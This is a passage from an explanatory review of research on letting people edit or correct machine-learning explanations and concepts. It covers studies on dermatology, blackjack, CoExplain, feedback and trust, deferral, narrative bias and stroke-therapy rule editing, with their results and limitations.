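*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller studies. In the first, 12 dermatology professionals classified each of ten photos as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A model gave its answer and showed concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider from 0 to 1. When a participant moved a slider, the model recomputed its answer.

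The seven people who used the sliders diagnosed 78.6% of photos correctly, compared with 78.0% for the five who didn't (p = 0.46). The model alone was right on 70%. Twelve people are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Nobody made diagnoses without the model, so the study also can't show whether having it helped.

In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack. The model identified the cards in a picture, reported concepts such as the player's total and the dealer's card, and recommended a move. Furby and colleagues counted a move as right if it matched a standard strategy guide, whether or not the player won the hand. Half the players had a model that was 98.9% accurate in testing. The other half had one that was 81.3% accurate, which the researchers had trained on a deck with different-looking aces and sevens.

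The table shows the share of right moves, leaving out the groups that also saw heat maps.

| What the player saw | Accurate model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, concepts and sliders (player didn't use them) | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move, concepts and sliders (player used them) | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Players who saw concepts did significantly better than those who saw only the recommended move (p = 0.042). Using the sliders brought no significant further gain over having no sliders (p = 0.27) or leaving them alone (p = 0.195). With the weaker model, slider users did better than every other group in the table, which makes sense because that model gave them more to correct. But each group had only 13 people, and the players chose whether to use the sliders, so this result has the same weakness as the one for sparrows.

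Every group with the accurate model made fewer correct moves than the model did in testing, so these players would probably have done better by accepting every recommendation.

### More accurate concepts, same answer

The dermatologists and the blackjack players with the weaker model generally made the concepts more accurate, but only the weaker blackjack model gave better answers as a result. Answers from the dermatologists' model and the stronger blackjack model mostly stayed about as accurate or got worse.

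The dermatologists moved sliders 93 times, and only 14 of these changes altered the model's diagnosis. On the roughly 32 photos where they used sliders, they agreed with the model's diagnosis 65.6% of the time both before and after their corrections, so the corrections brought the model no closer to their own opinion.

Furby and colleagues think that people and the models gave the concepts different weights. Suppose the bookkeeper's filter computes

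$$\text{score}=0.5\,(\text{time pressure})+2\,(\text{attachment})-1$$

A score above zero means fraud. The fake invoice is in the body of the email, so there is no attachment, and the filter has failed to detect the time pressure. The score is −1. The bookkeeper considers time pressure the clearest sign of fraud and changes its value from 0 to 1, but the score rises only to −0.5, so the filter still classifies the message as legitimate. All the concepts are now correct, but the filter's answer is still wrong. She had rightly decided not to pay from the start, and if she trusted the new answer because she had just corrected a concept, her decision would get worse.

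Furby and colleagues cite an earlier study that fits this explanation. In that study, the concepts people identified varied widely, and a model was less accurate using these concepts than using the ones it had detected itself. A blackjack player could also read the cards perfectly and still disagree with the recommended move because she has her own strategy.

Different weights probably aren't the only cause. People usually corrected two or three concepts, and a partial correction can remove an error that was cancelling out another. Many changes also weren't corrections. Furby and colleagues counted a change as an attempt to fix an error only if the person moved a slider once and left it close to 0 or 1. Only 48 of the dermatologists' 93 changes and 83 of the blackjack players' 243 met this definition. The rest included experiments to see how the model would react, and the model's accuracy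 after an experiment is weak evidence about the value of corrections.

The sliders may have confused players. A card is either an ace or it isn't, so it's unclear what a player means by setting "ace" to 0.6. Bogani and colleagues criticized the sliders for this reason and used on-off boxes instead. Collins and colleagues found a similar problem in the original labels for the bird photos, where people could mark a description as "probably" right. The model's accuracy sometimes changed a lot depending on the number the researchers chose for "probably". On-off boxes avoid this ambiguity, but they don't let people express uncertainty.

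### When the model improves but the person doesn't follow

A better answer from the model helps only if the person acts on it. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 18 machine-learning experts, most of them graduate students. Participants edited a feature attribution, not concepts, by choosing which parts of a bird photo the classifier should use. They then accepted or rejected the classifier's original answer, which was wrong for half of the photos.

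Over 1,400 decisions, participants were right 73.6% of the time with editing and 72.7% without, which is not a significant difference. They accepted too many wrong answers in both conditions. When the classifier kept its wrong answer after their edits, they rejected it only 53% of the time. When their edits led the classifier to the right species, they rejected its original wrong answer only 65% of the time.

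### Conditions for useful corrections

Bogani and colleagues conclude that editable concepts are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, when the concepts are easy to identify, and when people use them.

Difficulty here means how unsure people feel, not how often they make mistakes. Unaided participants scored about the same on emails (76%) and birds (73%). But people gave the highest confidence rating to 25% of email decisions and only 12% of bird decisions. Someone who is already sure that an email is fraudulent has little reason to inspect the model's concepts.

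When two of the researchers labelled the items independently, they agreed on 90% of the concept values for birds and 74% for emails. Since researchers who knew the definitions disagreed on about a quarter of the email values, a user's "correction" to one of those values may just be a different opinion.

These conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from comparing two experiments that differed in several ways. The sparrow task was less familiar, its concepts were clearer, and the bird model made more errors that correct concepts could fix. The last difference could matter as much as the other two, and it fits the blackjack results, where the sliders seemed to help only with the weaker model. Developers can check for such errors before involving users by giving the model the true concepts and seeing how much its answers improve.

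Medicine, where specialists already use agreed concepts, offers a little encouraging evidence. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes one that reported more accurate scoring of prostate scans when seven participants used interactive concept explanations. Two other studies on prostate scans, with ten participants each, tested feature attributions and found little or no benefit. The review notes that these studies differed in design and size, and the study of concept explanations was too small to settle the question.

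### Should the system ask for corrections?

Since many people never edit, a system could ask for help instead of waiting for it. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a model to decide which concepts to hand over to a person. If a wrong concept costs 1 and asking costs $\lambda$, the model should ask when

$$P(\text{model wrong})>\lambda+P(\text{person wrong})$$

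Suppose the filter has a 30% chance of being wrong about time pressure, the bookkeeper has a 15% chance, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The filter should prompt her for the value, because 0.30 is more than 0.15 + 0.1. If she had a 25% chance of being wrong, the filter should use its own value.

Pugnana and colleagues tested the method on bird photos with simulated users whose mistakes were based on how unsure the original annotators had been. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%, and models that could query users about concepts gave no more accurate answers than models that couldn't. Testing with simulated users who were always right would have hidden this problem.

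Experts may make far fewer mistakes. *Expertise Is What We Want* (2025) reports that a clinician reviewed 12,532 facts that an AI system had extracted about 100 cancer patients. The clinician correctly changed 1.3% of them and introduced errors into 0.1%. The review therefore raised the facts' accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points, but these figures don't show whether it improved treatment decisions. Under Pugnana and colleagues' rule, checking every fact would be worthwhile only if the burden of each check were less than about 1.2% of the harm from an error. That could easily be true for a fact that determines a patient's treatment, but probably not for most others.

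## Does editing explanations increase engagement, understanding and trust?

Letting people edit an AI system's explanations could be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve decisions. They might pay closer attention to the system, learn how it works, or become more willing to use it. Researchers often discuss these benefits together but measure them in different ways, and one can rise while another falls.

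Researchers can measure engagement by what people do, such as how many edits they make and how long they spend on them. To measure understanding, they usually ask people to predict the model's answers or rate their own grasp of it. They can measure trust through ratings or through choices, such as whether someone bets money on the system's forecasts. For example, a loan officer might spend an hour editing a lender's rules, predict every decision afterwards because the rules are now her own, and trust the model more than its accuracy warrants.

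### Predicting a model after editing it

Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain, which turns an edited decision tree into a neural network, with 43 people aged 19 to 30 recruited from a university mailing list. Fifteen could only read the model's tree. Another 14 wrote and edited a tree by hand, and the remaining 14 could also ask the AI to adjust the tree's thresholds or reorganize it.

Each participant did three tasks: judging whether someone has a high income, whether a house has a high price, and whether someone has a high risk of heart disease. Every task came with a guideline, a small tree that served as background knowledge. Participants then went through 20 cases. For each case, they predicted the model's answer, which wasn't always correct, first without seeing the model's tree and then with it on the screen. They then saw the model's answer and the true one. The two editing groups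 could revise their rules along the way.

The table shows how often people predicted the model's answer correctly, first without the tree and then with it.

| Task | Read only | Editing by hand | Editing with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 67% → 77% | 81% → 88% | 81% → 92% |
| House price | 62% → 62% | 83% → 90% | 81% → 88% |
| Heart disease | 61% → 74% | 89% → 93% | 84% → 94% |

Guessing would score 50%. Both editing groups did significantly better than the readers (p < 0.0001) and didn't differ significantly from each other. Editors also rated their own understanding of the model's decisions higher, at 1.7 (by hand) and 1.4 (with AI help) on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.3 for readers.

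### Understanding a model or remembering a rule?

The groups weren't predicting the same model, though. Chen and colleagues split each dataset in two, trained the original model on one part and derived the guideline from the other, so that the model would clash with what participants had learned. For income and heart disease they split the records by sex, so a reader might study a guideline based on women and then predict a model trained on men. An editor had an easier job because her model followed a tree she had written herself.

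Suppose a loan officer writes "if the applicant earns at least 40,000, approve", and the system adopts the rule. To predict its answer for someone who earns 45,000, she only has to remember what she wrote. One of the manual editors said much the same, "I know the rule well because I created it."

In 1978, the psychologists Slamecka and Graf named this advantage the *generation effect*. People remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. In one of their experiments, described in Andy Matuschak's notes, *Generation effect*, some people read a rhyming pair such as "wave / cave" and others completed "wave / c??e". Those who filled in the gaps remembered the words better. *The generation effect* (2007) combined the results of 86 studies and found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person who generated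 the material would remember more than about 66% of those who read it. McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, analysed 310 experiments to compare explanations of the effect.

Chen and colleagues credit the generation effect for the editors' results. It probably contributed, but the gaps between editors and readers were about 0.9 to 2.0 standard deviations, larger than 0.40. That comparison is rough, because filling in two letters is very different from writing a decision tree. Still, much of the gap probably arose because the readers' model contradicted their guideline.

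With the tree on the screen, when nobody had to remember anything, editors scored 88% to 94% and readers only 62% to 77%, so memory can't explain that gap. For house prices, seeing the tree didn't help readers at all. The trees matched their networks on about 97% of cases on average, so anyone who followed a typical tree exactly should have scored close to that. Some readers may have answered from their own beliefs instead. One objected that extra bedrooms led to a low price when logically they should raise it. Readers' trees were also less familiar. Turning one into the guideline would have taken 13.7 edits on average, compared with 3.1 for a tree edited by hand.

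The group with AI help provides the best evidence that editors learned something beyond their own rules. They accepted about 90% of the AI's edits, so their final trees were only partly their own work, yet they predicted the model about as well as the manual editors. One participant learned from the AI's suggestions that age wasn't a strong factor. Another was confused when the AI swapped the positions of age and cholesterol. But participants in this group had just reviewed the edits they accepted, so memory may have helped them too.

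People may also not have been assigned to the groups fully at random. The 14 manual editors appear to be the same people whose rule-writing sessions shaped CoExplain's design, because Chen and colleagues say they analysed the predictions from those sessions in the main study. A fairer test would also give each editor's finished model to a reader, so that both predicted the same thing.

### Easier to predict but less accurate

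Users can easily predict a model that follows their rules, even if the rules are bad. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured the final models' accuracy on both kinds of data.

| Test data | Read only | Editing by hand | Editing with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the original training data | 79% | 60% | 70% |
| Like the data behind the guidelines | 50% | 71% | 76% |

The read-only column describes the original model, which nobody in that group could change. Editing by hand made the model 19 points less accurate on data like its training data, and AI help roughly halved that loss. On the guideline data, the edited models did better than the original on average, but the overall difference between groups wasn't statistically significant and varied a lot by task. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the editors had the guideline to work from.

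The value of this trade-off depends on where the lender or hospital will use the model. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues compare the guideline data to textbook knowledge that doesn't transfer directly to practice, and say that the original data represent the real world. If so, editing gave people a model they could predict better but should have relied on less.

### The cost in effort

With AI help, average editing time fell from 7.2 minutes to 3.4, the number of edits from 14 to 9, and the rounds of revision from 3.6 to 1.6. Chen and colleagues treat these numbers as measures of engagement but interpret the drop as greater efficiency. It could also mean that people thought less about their rules. One participant didn't insist on keeping a tree's structure because the AI would "just give me a better one". But another complained that the AI had dropped bathrooms and bedrooms from the house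 price rules, and a third used the similarity sliders to make it keep a favourite attribute.

The time saved may be smaller than it looks. If the manual editors did come from the earlier rule-writing sessions, they were told to explain their reasoning aloud as they worked, which may have slowed them down.

Editing rules can take less time than labelling examples. For heart disease, Chen and colleagues estimated that someone would have to label 148 records, taking about 16 minutes at 6.6 seconds each, before an ordinary retrained model matched CoExplain's results on the guideline data. But this comparison favours editing, because the labels came from the guideline tree. The editors could see that tree and copy as much of it as they liked, while the retrained model had to learn it from examples.

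More control can also discourage users. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan) cites several studies in which extra control increased users' mental effort, which can lead them to use the controls less.

### Explanations without a way to respond

People may be unhappy if they can see a bad reason for a prediction and can't do anything about it. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a naive Bayes classifier that sorted emails about hockey and baseball. Participants imagined they were sorting their boss's mail and reviewed 20 of the classifier's predictions. Half saw the three words that mattered most to each prediction. A third of all participants gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third named the three words the classifier should have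 used.

The classifier didn't change while people were reviewing its predictions, so a visible improvement couldn't influence their opinions. The researchers told those who gave feedback that the classifier would learn from their answers afterwards.

The experiment ran twice, with 180 people each time. In the first experiment, the classifier was only 76.5% accurate. The table shows the share of participants who said they would feel frustrated if they had to use the classifier.

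| | No feedback | Feedback on labels | Feedback on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

Explanations significantly increased frustration, and both kinds of feedback significantly reduced it. Frustration was highest when people saw an explanation but couldn't respond. The interaction between explanations and feedback wasn't significant, though Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected explanations to be especially frustrating without feedback. Explanations raised frustration by 23 to 35 percentage points whether or not people could respond. The comments suggest that people were mainly frustrated by how poor the classifier was, which the highlighted words made obvious.

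Trust also fell with explanations and rose with feedback. The extra trust may have been justified, since people who gave feedback expected the classifier to learn from it. When the researchers later applied each person's feedback, average accuracy rose to 83.6% with corrected labels and 86.2% with suggested words. Seeing an explanation barely affected these gains, although people who saw the classifier's words were somewhat more likely to repeat them.

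But suggesting words also lowered people's opinion of the classifier's current accuracy, compared with people who gave no feedback, even though it made them more willing to trust and use the classifier. Measuring only one of these effects would have been misleading.

In the second experiment the classifier was 94.4% accurate. People were less frustrated, and neither explanations nor feedback made a significant difference to frustration. Explanations made people feel they understood the classifier better, which hadn't happened with the weak one. People trusted the classifier less when the researchers asked them for better words without showing them the classifier's own than when they saw no explanations and gave no feedback, perhaps because it's hard to suggest better words without knowing which ones the classifier used.

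In both experiments, participants rated being able to give feedback as very important, with averages of 6.4 and 6.3 out of 7. But in the experiments with editable concepts for emails and sparrows, about a third of the people who could edit never did.

### Improvements that never happened

Many people expect a model to improve without feedback. In the experiment with the weak classifier, Smith-Renner and colleagues showed people an email that the classifier had already sorted wrongly and asked how it would sort that email now. Among those who had given no feedback, 53% thought the classifier would get it right. Some wrote that it would learn from its mistakes or that such programs get better as they run. Only 13% of this group explained that the classifier had nothing to learn from.

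Honeycutt and colleagues found that people can also believe a system has improved when it hasn't. In two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 university students, participants reviewed passages that a classifier had labelled as history or computer science, with the five most influential words highlighted in each. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the labels and rated the words, and a third did the same and also chose better words. The classifier was right on 80% of the passages in every round and never used any feedback. To make the groups that gave feedback believe it did, the researchers had them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated.

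In both experiments, people's estimates of the classifier's accuracy rose between the first round and the third, even among those who gave no feedback and whom the researchers had given no reason to expect a change. The order of the passages can't explain the rise, because the second experiment varied it. The level of feedback did not significantly affect perceived accuracy, trust or how relevant people found the highlighted words. A user's impression that a system is learning from her corrections is therefore weak evidence that it is.

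People also perceived a decline in accuracy that hadn't happened when the task involved images. In another experiment, 107 online workers checked a simulated face detector that was also right 80% of the time. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also fixed the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones around missed faces. On average, people's estimates of the detector's accuracy fell between the first and third rounds. Those who fixed boxes rated its change over time more negatively than those who only marked the results. Telling people that the detector was learning from them had no significant effect.

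Honeycutt and colleagues go further in their abstract, writing that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively right answer. Their tests for the image experiment don't support this, because neither trust nor estimated accuracy differed significantly between the people who fixed boxes and those who didn't. The difference in estimated accuracy came close to significance, with a printed p-value of 0.050, though the F statistic beside it implies about 0.057. The significant result, on perceived change, had a p-value only just below 0.05.

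The stronger claim matches the researchers' earlier study from 2020. However, two of the four groups in the image experiment reuse data from that study, so the experiment wouldn't have been fully independent confirmation even if the tests had been significant.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the image and text results differed because the image feedback was objective and the text feedback was partly subjective. Whether a picture contains a face is a matter of fact, so fixing boxes feels like cleaning up after a faulty system. People can reasonably disagree about which words matter most, so choosing words may feel more like teaching the system their own view.

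This is plausible, but the experiments differed in other ways. The text classifier gave reasons for its answers, while a box around a face is hardly an explanation, as the researchers acknowledge. People who gave no feedback on the text saw an improvement, which teaching the system can't explain. In the hockey and baseball experiment with the weak classifier, choosing words was just as subjective but still lowered perceived accuracy.

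### Will people use a system they can adjust?

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) measured whether people chose to use an algorithm when money was at stake, which ratings of trust don't show. Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are.

In their first experiment, 288 participants predicted how high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus. Most participants had to choose between using their own forecasts and those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they couldn't change the model's forecasts, only 32% chose the model. That share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could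 overrule half of the forecasts. Participants with these options also made smaller errors on average, because more of them relied on the model.

People chose the model more often when they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could change them by up to five or 10 percentiles and 68% when the limit was two. People adjusted the forecasts less than they were allowed to. The average change was five percentiles with a limit of 10 and 1.3 with a limit of two.

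The preference also persisted after people had used the model. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust its forecasts were more satisfied with the process than people who hadn't. They were also more likely to believe that the model was better than they were, and to choose it for later forecasts.

Nobody in these experiments saw or edited an explanation, and changing a forecast didn't change the model. But if the same preference applies to explanations, even a small edit could make people more willing to use a system, whether or not the edit improves it. That willingness helped in the forecasting experiments because the model forecast better than the participants. However, Dietvorst and colleagues found in a supplementary study that people also preferred to use another non-expert's forecasts when they could modify them. Letting people edit explanations might therefore make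 them more willing to use a bad model as well as a good one.

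## When do users' corrections reinforce errors, and what limits the damage?

Corrections bring a model closer to the user's opinion, which helps only when the user is right. In an invented example, a junk mail filter is right about 80% of messages and its user is right about 70%. She overrules the filter whenever they disagree. If they make their mistakes independently, 100 messages divide up like this:

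| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filter right | 56 | 24 |
| Filter wrong | 14 | 6 |

At first the user and the filter agree on 62 of 100 messages, 56 that both get right and six that both get wrong. Her corrections fix 14 of the filter's mistakes but turn 24 of its right answers into wrong ones. Agreement rises from 62% to 100%, while the filter's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%.

To her, the filter seems to get better with every correction. Neither a user's agreement nor a fall in the number of corrections is therefore evidence that a model is correct. Developers can check this only by comparing the model's answers with labels that didn't come from that user. Similarly, CoExplain's manual editors could predict their models well but had made them less accurate on data like the original training data.

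### Should a system always obey its user?

The filter in this example gets worse because it applies every correction. Kulesza and colleagues designed EluciDebug to always honour feedback so that people would keep giving it. But Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) point out in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* that a model which strictly follows its user has no protection against the user's mistakes. They suggest treating corrections as noisy observations that other evidence can outweigh.

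For example, suppose the filter gives a message a 90% probability of being junk, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the user says it's legitimate. If she is right 70% of the time, her answer multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7:

$$9\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx 3.9$$

The message is still 79% likely to be junk. If she were right 95% of the time, the odds of junk would fall to about 0.47, or a probability of 32%, so the message should go to the inbox. These figures are correct if the filter's probabilities are accurate, she is equally reliable on both kinds of mail, and her mistakes are independent of the filter's.

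Honouring feedback still makes sense for matters of taste. If a newsletter is junk only when the user is tired of it, she is right by definition and the filter should apply her correction. For matters of fact, a reasonable compromise would be to apply her correction to the message she is correcting and wait for more evidence before changing how the filter treats other mail. She would see that her correction had an effect, and a mistaken correction would affect only one message.

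### Learning when to ask

A system can also ask for corrections only where the user is likely to be right. In the invented example, suppose a quarter of the mail comes from suppliers. The user is right about 94% of that mail and the filter about 62%. On the rest, she is right 62% of the time and the filter 86%. These figures average out to the same 70% and 80% as before. If the filter left supplier mail to her and sorted everything else itself, the two together would be right 88% of the time:

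$$0.25(94\%)+0.75(86\%)=88\%$$

Pugnana and colleagues train a model to find this division of labour. They give each concept an extra possible output, "defer", which hands the question to a person. For each training example, the developers need the right value and the person's own answer. The basic loss is

$$\ell=-\log q(\text{right value})-h\,\log q(\text{defer})$$

Here $q$ is the probability the model gives to an output, and $h$ is 1 if the person answered correctly and 0 otherwise. Training always raises the probability of the right value, but raises that of "defer" only on examples the person got right. Over many similar examples, "defer" becomes the most probable output where the person is right more often than the model's best guess. A second version of the loss adds a penalty for asking the person.

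One of their tests used labels that people had previously given to photos of everyday things. The model's concepts couldn't distinguish some categories, such as deer and cats, so people's answers could improve its accuracy. When there was no penalty for questions, the model classified about 82% of the photos, people classified the rest, and the combined accuracy was 98.4%. With a high penalty, accuracy fell to 82.9%. In an example from the bird photos, grass partly hid a sparrow. Answers about only five of the model's 112 concepts changed its prediction from the wrong species to the right one.

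The method needs a record of how a particular person answered questions with known answers. A new user would have no such record, and an experienced one might improve or get tired. The method also doesn't address what to do when a user volunteers a correction. No live users took part in the tests.

### Reasonable explanations from a bad model

A user whose corrections are all good can still leave most of a model's mistakes in place, because she can only correct what she sees. In explanatory interactive learning, the program usually shows her cases where the model has low confidence, so she seldom sees the mistakes it makes with high confidence. For example, an email filter might give every message from a supplier's hijacked account a 99% probability of being legitimate. The filter would show her borderline newsletters, with sensible reasons for its classifications, but not the scam messages.

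Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, call the resulting false impression *narrative bias*. They measure it as the model's F1 score on the cases the user sees minus its score on a test set. To produce the problem, they made a dataset of 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points in 25 small clusters. A classifier that had found some of the red clusters kept selecting nearby points for its queries, and after 140 queries it was still missing other clusters. Across 100 rounds, narrative bias averaged 0.30 and 0.34 for two common ways of choosing queries.

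Their remedy is a *global explanation*, which summarizes how the model behaves on all cases instead of one. The program fits a small decision tree to the classifier and turns the tree into rules, usually 5 to 30. The user looks for a wrong rule and supplies an example that contradicts it. The program then adds the example to the training data, retrains the classifier and writes new rules. A doctor could quickly judge a rule like one from a test on hepatitis records, which predicted death for patients aged 39 to 48 with more than a certain level of an enzyme in the blood.

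On the red and blue points, the classifier's F1 score averaged 0.70 with global explanations and 0.55 with the best alternative. The advantage was much less clear on real data, where Popordanoska and colleagues planted confident mistakes in 15 public datasets and their method had the best or joint best score on only seven. They also report far less narrative bias, but the test almost guaranteed that result. The simulated user picked a mistake whenever she could find one, so the cases she saw could hardly make the classifier look good.

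The rules can hide mistakes too, because they only approximate the classifier. Popordanoska and colleagues use this bound:

$$L(h,h^*)\le L(g,g^*)+2\rho$$

$L$ is the share of cases on which two classifiers disagree. The user's classifier is $h$, the ideal one is $h^*$, and $g$ and $g^*$ are the rules that summarize them. The last term, $\rho$, is the largest share of cases on which any classifier disagrees with its own summary. If $\rho$ is 5%, a user who corrects every fault in the rules could still have a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time.

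Simulated users who picked the worst rule only 50–80% of the time did nearly as well as more attentive ones. But real people would have to read up to 30 rules after every update. The researchers acknowledge that this takes more effort than checking single cases, so they suggest showing the rules only occasionally.

Some evidence from human users supports the broader idea of looking beyond the cases a program selects. Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues (2019), in *AnchorViz*, studied a tool that displays unlabelled data as an interactive map. People using it found more of a classifier's errors than random or uncertainty-based selection did. Early in training, they also needed fewer labels to build classifiers about as good as those made with standard tools. The map shows the data and not the model's reasons, so the study supports only part of the case for global explanations.

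### Does the order of the cases sway people?

The program also determines the order of its questions, which could affect how carefully people make corrections. In a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a system succeed early relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while people who saw it fail early underestimated it. But participants in that study chose which cases to inspect and couldn't correct the system.

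*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments closer to explanatory interactive learning, with a total of 713 participants. Participants saw blurred photos, each containing one face. A box showed where an image classifier had supposedly found the face, and participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. There was no real classifier, so the researchers could control exactly when the box was wrong.

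In the first experiment, 359 people each checked 40 photos. For every participant, the box was right in 60% of the photos. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third.

| Accuracy of the boxes | Share of the face covered by the participant's box | Overlap with wrong boxes on hard photos | Rating of the model, out of 7 |
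|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.76 | 0.19 | 3.06 |
| Constant | 0.75 | 0.24 | 3.11 |
| Falling | 0.76 | 0.24 | 3.13 |

Order has a clear effect only in the third column. People who saw many mistakes early on stayed slightly further from the wrong boxes when the photo was hard. Even perfect corrections would have overlapped with the wrong boxes by about 0.13 on average, because half of those boxes covered a quarter of the face. The early mistakes therefore made people a little more careful, but their corrections were no more accurate overall.

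The second experiment, with 354 people, had two sessions of 40 photos. In the first session, the boxes were right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. After a five-second pause for a supposed update, everyone saw the same second session, in which 60% of the boxes were right. In that session, all three groups covered 0.78 of the face on average, and they didn't differ significantly in how far they agreed with the boxes or how they rated the model. When the box was wrong, the group that had seen the model improve from 40% to 60% covered 0.68 of the face, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for the others. The difference was statistically significant but too small to matter much, and the researchers think it may be noise.

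These results are reassuring, especially since people seem to have reset their expectations after the update. Photo difficulty mattered far more than photo order. In the first experiment, participants covered 88% of the face on easy photos and 62% on hard ones.

A developer who is still worried about order effects can shuffle the cases within a session with almost no effort. However, finding a face is a simple task with one right answer, and order could matter more when people judge concepts or written reasons. The experiments also never used the corrections to update a model, so they couldn't show whether small biases grow from one update to the next.

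### Fixing one case and breaking others

People can also make mistakes by focusing on whatever is in front of them. Wu and colleagues studied this with 25 people who had taken machine learning courses or built models. Each participant got a classifier, trained on 400 film reviews, that used about 6,460 words and short phrases to judge whether a review was positive or negative. Participants saw 56 of the most informative words, one at a time, and judged whether each was relevant. If a participant marked a word as irrelevant, the program removed it and retrained the classifier.

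For each word, participants saw ten examples of its use and the classifier's F1 score with and without it. The program computed these scores on the same 100 reviews every time. After the last word, the researchers tested the classifier on 2,500 other reviews.

| Reviews used for the score | F1 before | F1 after 56 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 that participants got scores for | 0.767 | 0.807 |
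| The other 2,500 | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The score shown on the screen rose by four points, but the more important score, on the 2,500 reviews, fell by about one. The fall wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.23), so the safest conclusion is that the 17 minutes of work made no difference. Scores on the 2,500 reviews went up and down along the way, even for participants whose classifiers ended up better, and Wu and colleagues couldn't find what set those participants apart.

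The rise on the small set is an example of *overfitting*, which means fitting a model to chance patterns in particular data. A score from 100 reviews can easily be off by four points through chance. If removing a word happens to correct the model's predictions for two of those reviews, the displayed score improves, even if the word is useful in thousands of others. Someone who makes 56 decisions using the same 100 reviews could mistake a chance improvement for a real one each time.

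Participants also considered how positive or negative a word sounded, which counted about three times as much in their decisions as the score. In a related study, 100 online workers weighed the two in much the same way. To see whether another strategy would work better, Wu and colleagues simulated users who followed only the score, only the sound of the words, or both. They ran 97,200 simulations with film reviews, tweets and emails, and none of the three strategies improved the classifiers on average. Editing helped slightly with 500 labelled examples and hurt slightly with 5,000.

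Wu and colleagues' participants could only remove words, most of which were probably useful, and saw no explanation of how the classifier weighed them. EluciDebug's users had more options and information, and they improved their classifiers. Wu and colleagues don't claim that interactive correction is useless, but their study shows that even people with training can't rely on a score they check after every edit.

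An explanation can also persuade the user that a coincidence in the data is meaningful. Suppose the word "Tuesday" appears in most of last month's junk mail by chance. The filter highlights the word, and the user, who hadn't thought about it before, agrees that it looks suspicious. If the filter treats her answer as new evidence, it counts the same few messages twice.

Wu and colleagues recommend showing people the model's overall behaviour before inviting them to change it. *Orbit* (2024) describes a tool for designing ranking systems that takes a similar approach, showing individual examples and overall results together.

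### Warnings and previews for stroke therapists

In *RuleEdit*, Lee and Teo tested two safeguards with nine therapists experienced in stroke rehabilitation and 12 less experienced health workers and students. Participants watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth and graded how complete the movement was and whether the patient compensated for weakness, for example by leaning.

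A neural network also graded each video and showed which measurements had most influenced its grade. One version of the system added a warning when the network's grade conflicted with three simple rules, each of which turned one measurement of the movement into a grade. Participants first judged the videos alone, then made 14 decisions with each version. The researchers chose the cases so that the network was right on ten and wrong on four.

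| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the network's grade | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| Right after seeing it | 69.7% | 82.0% |
| Wrong grades from the network accepted | 58.4% | 37.9% |
| Right grades from the network rejected | 11.9% | 4.8% |

The network alone was right on 71% of these cases, so participants without warnings would have done slightly better by accepting every grade. With warnings, participants did much better than either the network or their own first judgements. The 12-point difference between the two versions was statistically significant (p < 0.001), and both experts and novices benefited from the warnings.

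The warnings worked partly because the rules provided a check separate from the network. On a scale where 1 is perfect, conflict with the rules scored 0.64 for identifying the network's mistakes, while the network's own uncertainty scored 0.46 to 0.49. Even with warnings, participants accepted more than a third of the wrong grades.

In the second part of the study, participants chose rules and changed their thresholds. Before they committed an edit, the system showed its likely effect on performance on held-out cases. A richer preview also mapped how patients would move relative to one another and to the centre of each grade. Each edit was made in a layer on top of the unchanged network and normally applied to one patient. Lee and Teo then tested the effect of applying the edits to other patients too.

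| Preview | Change for the edited patient | Change when edits were pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Projected performance | +11.5% | +2.4% |
| Projected performance and map | +36.4% | −5.1% |

The richer preview tripled the local gains but made the pooled edits harmful, and both differences were significant (p < 0.001). This is probably because the map helped people fit a rule more closely to one patient. For example, a therapist might relax the threshold for leaning because a patient has always sat at an angle, and the new threshold would miss real compensation in others. In a separate test, retraining the network on everyone's feedback slightly improved its grades for range of movement at best, but made its grades for compensation much worse.

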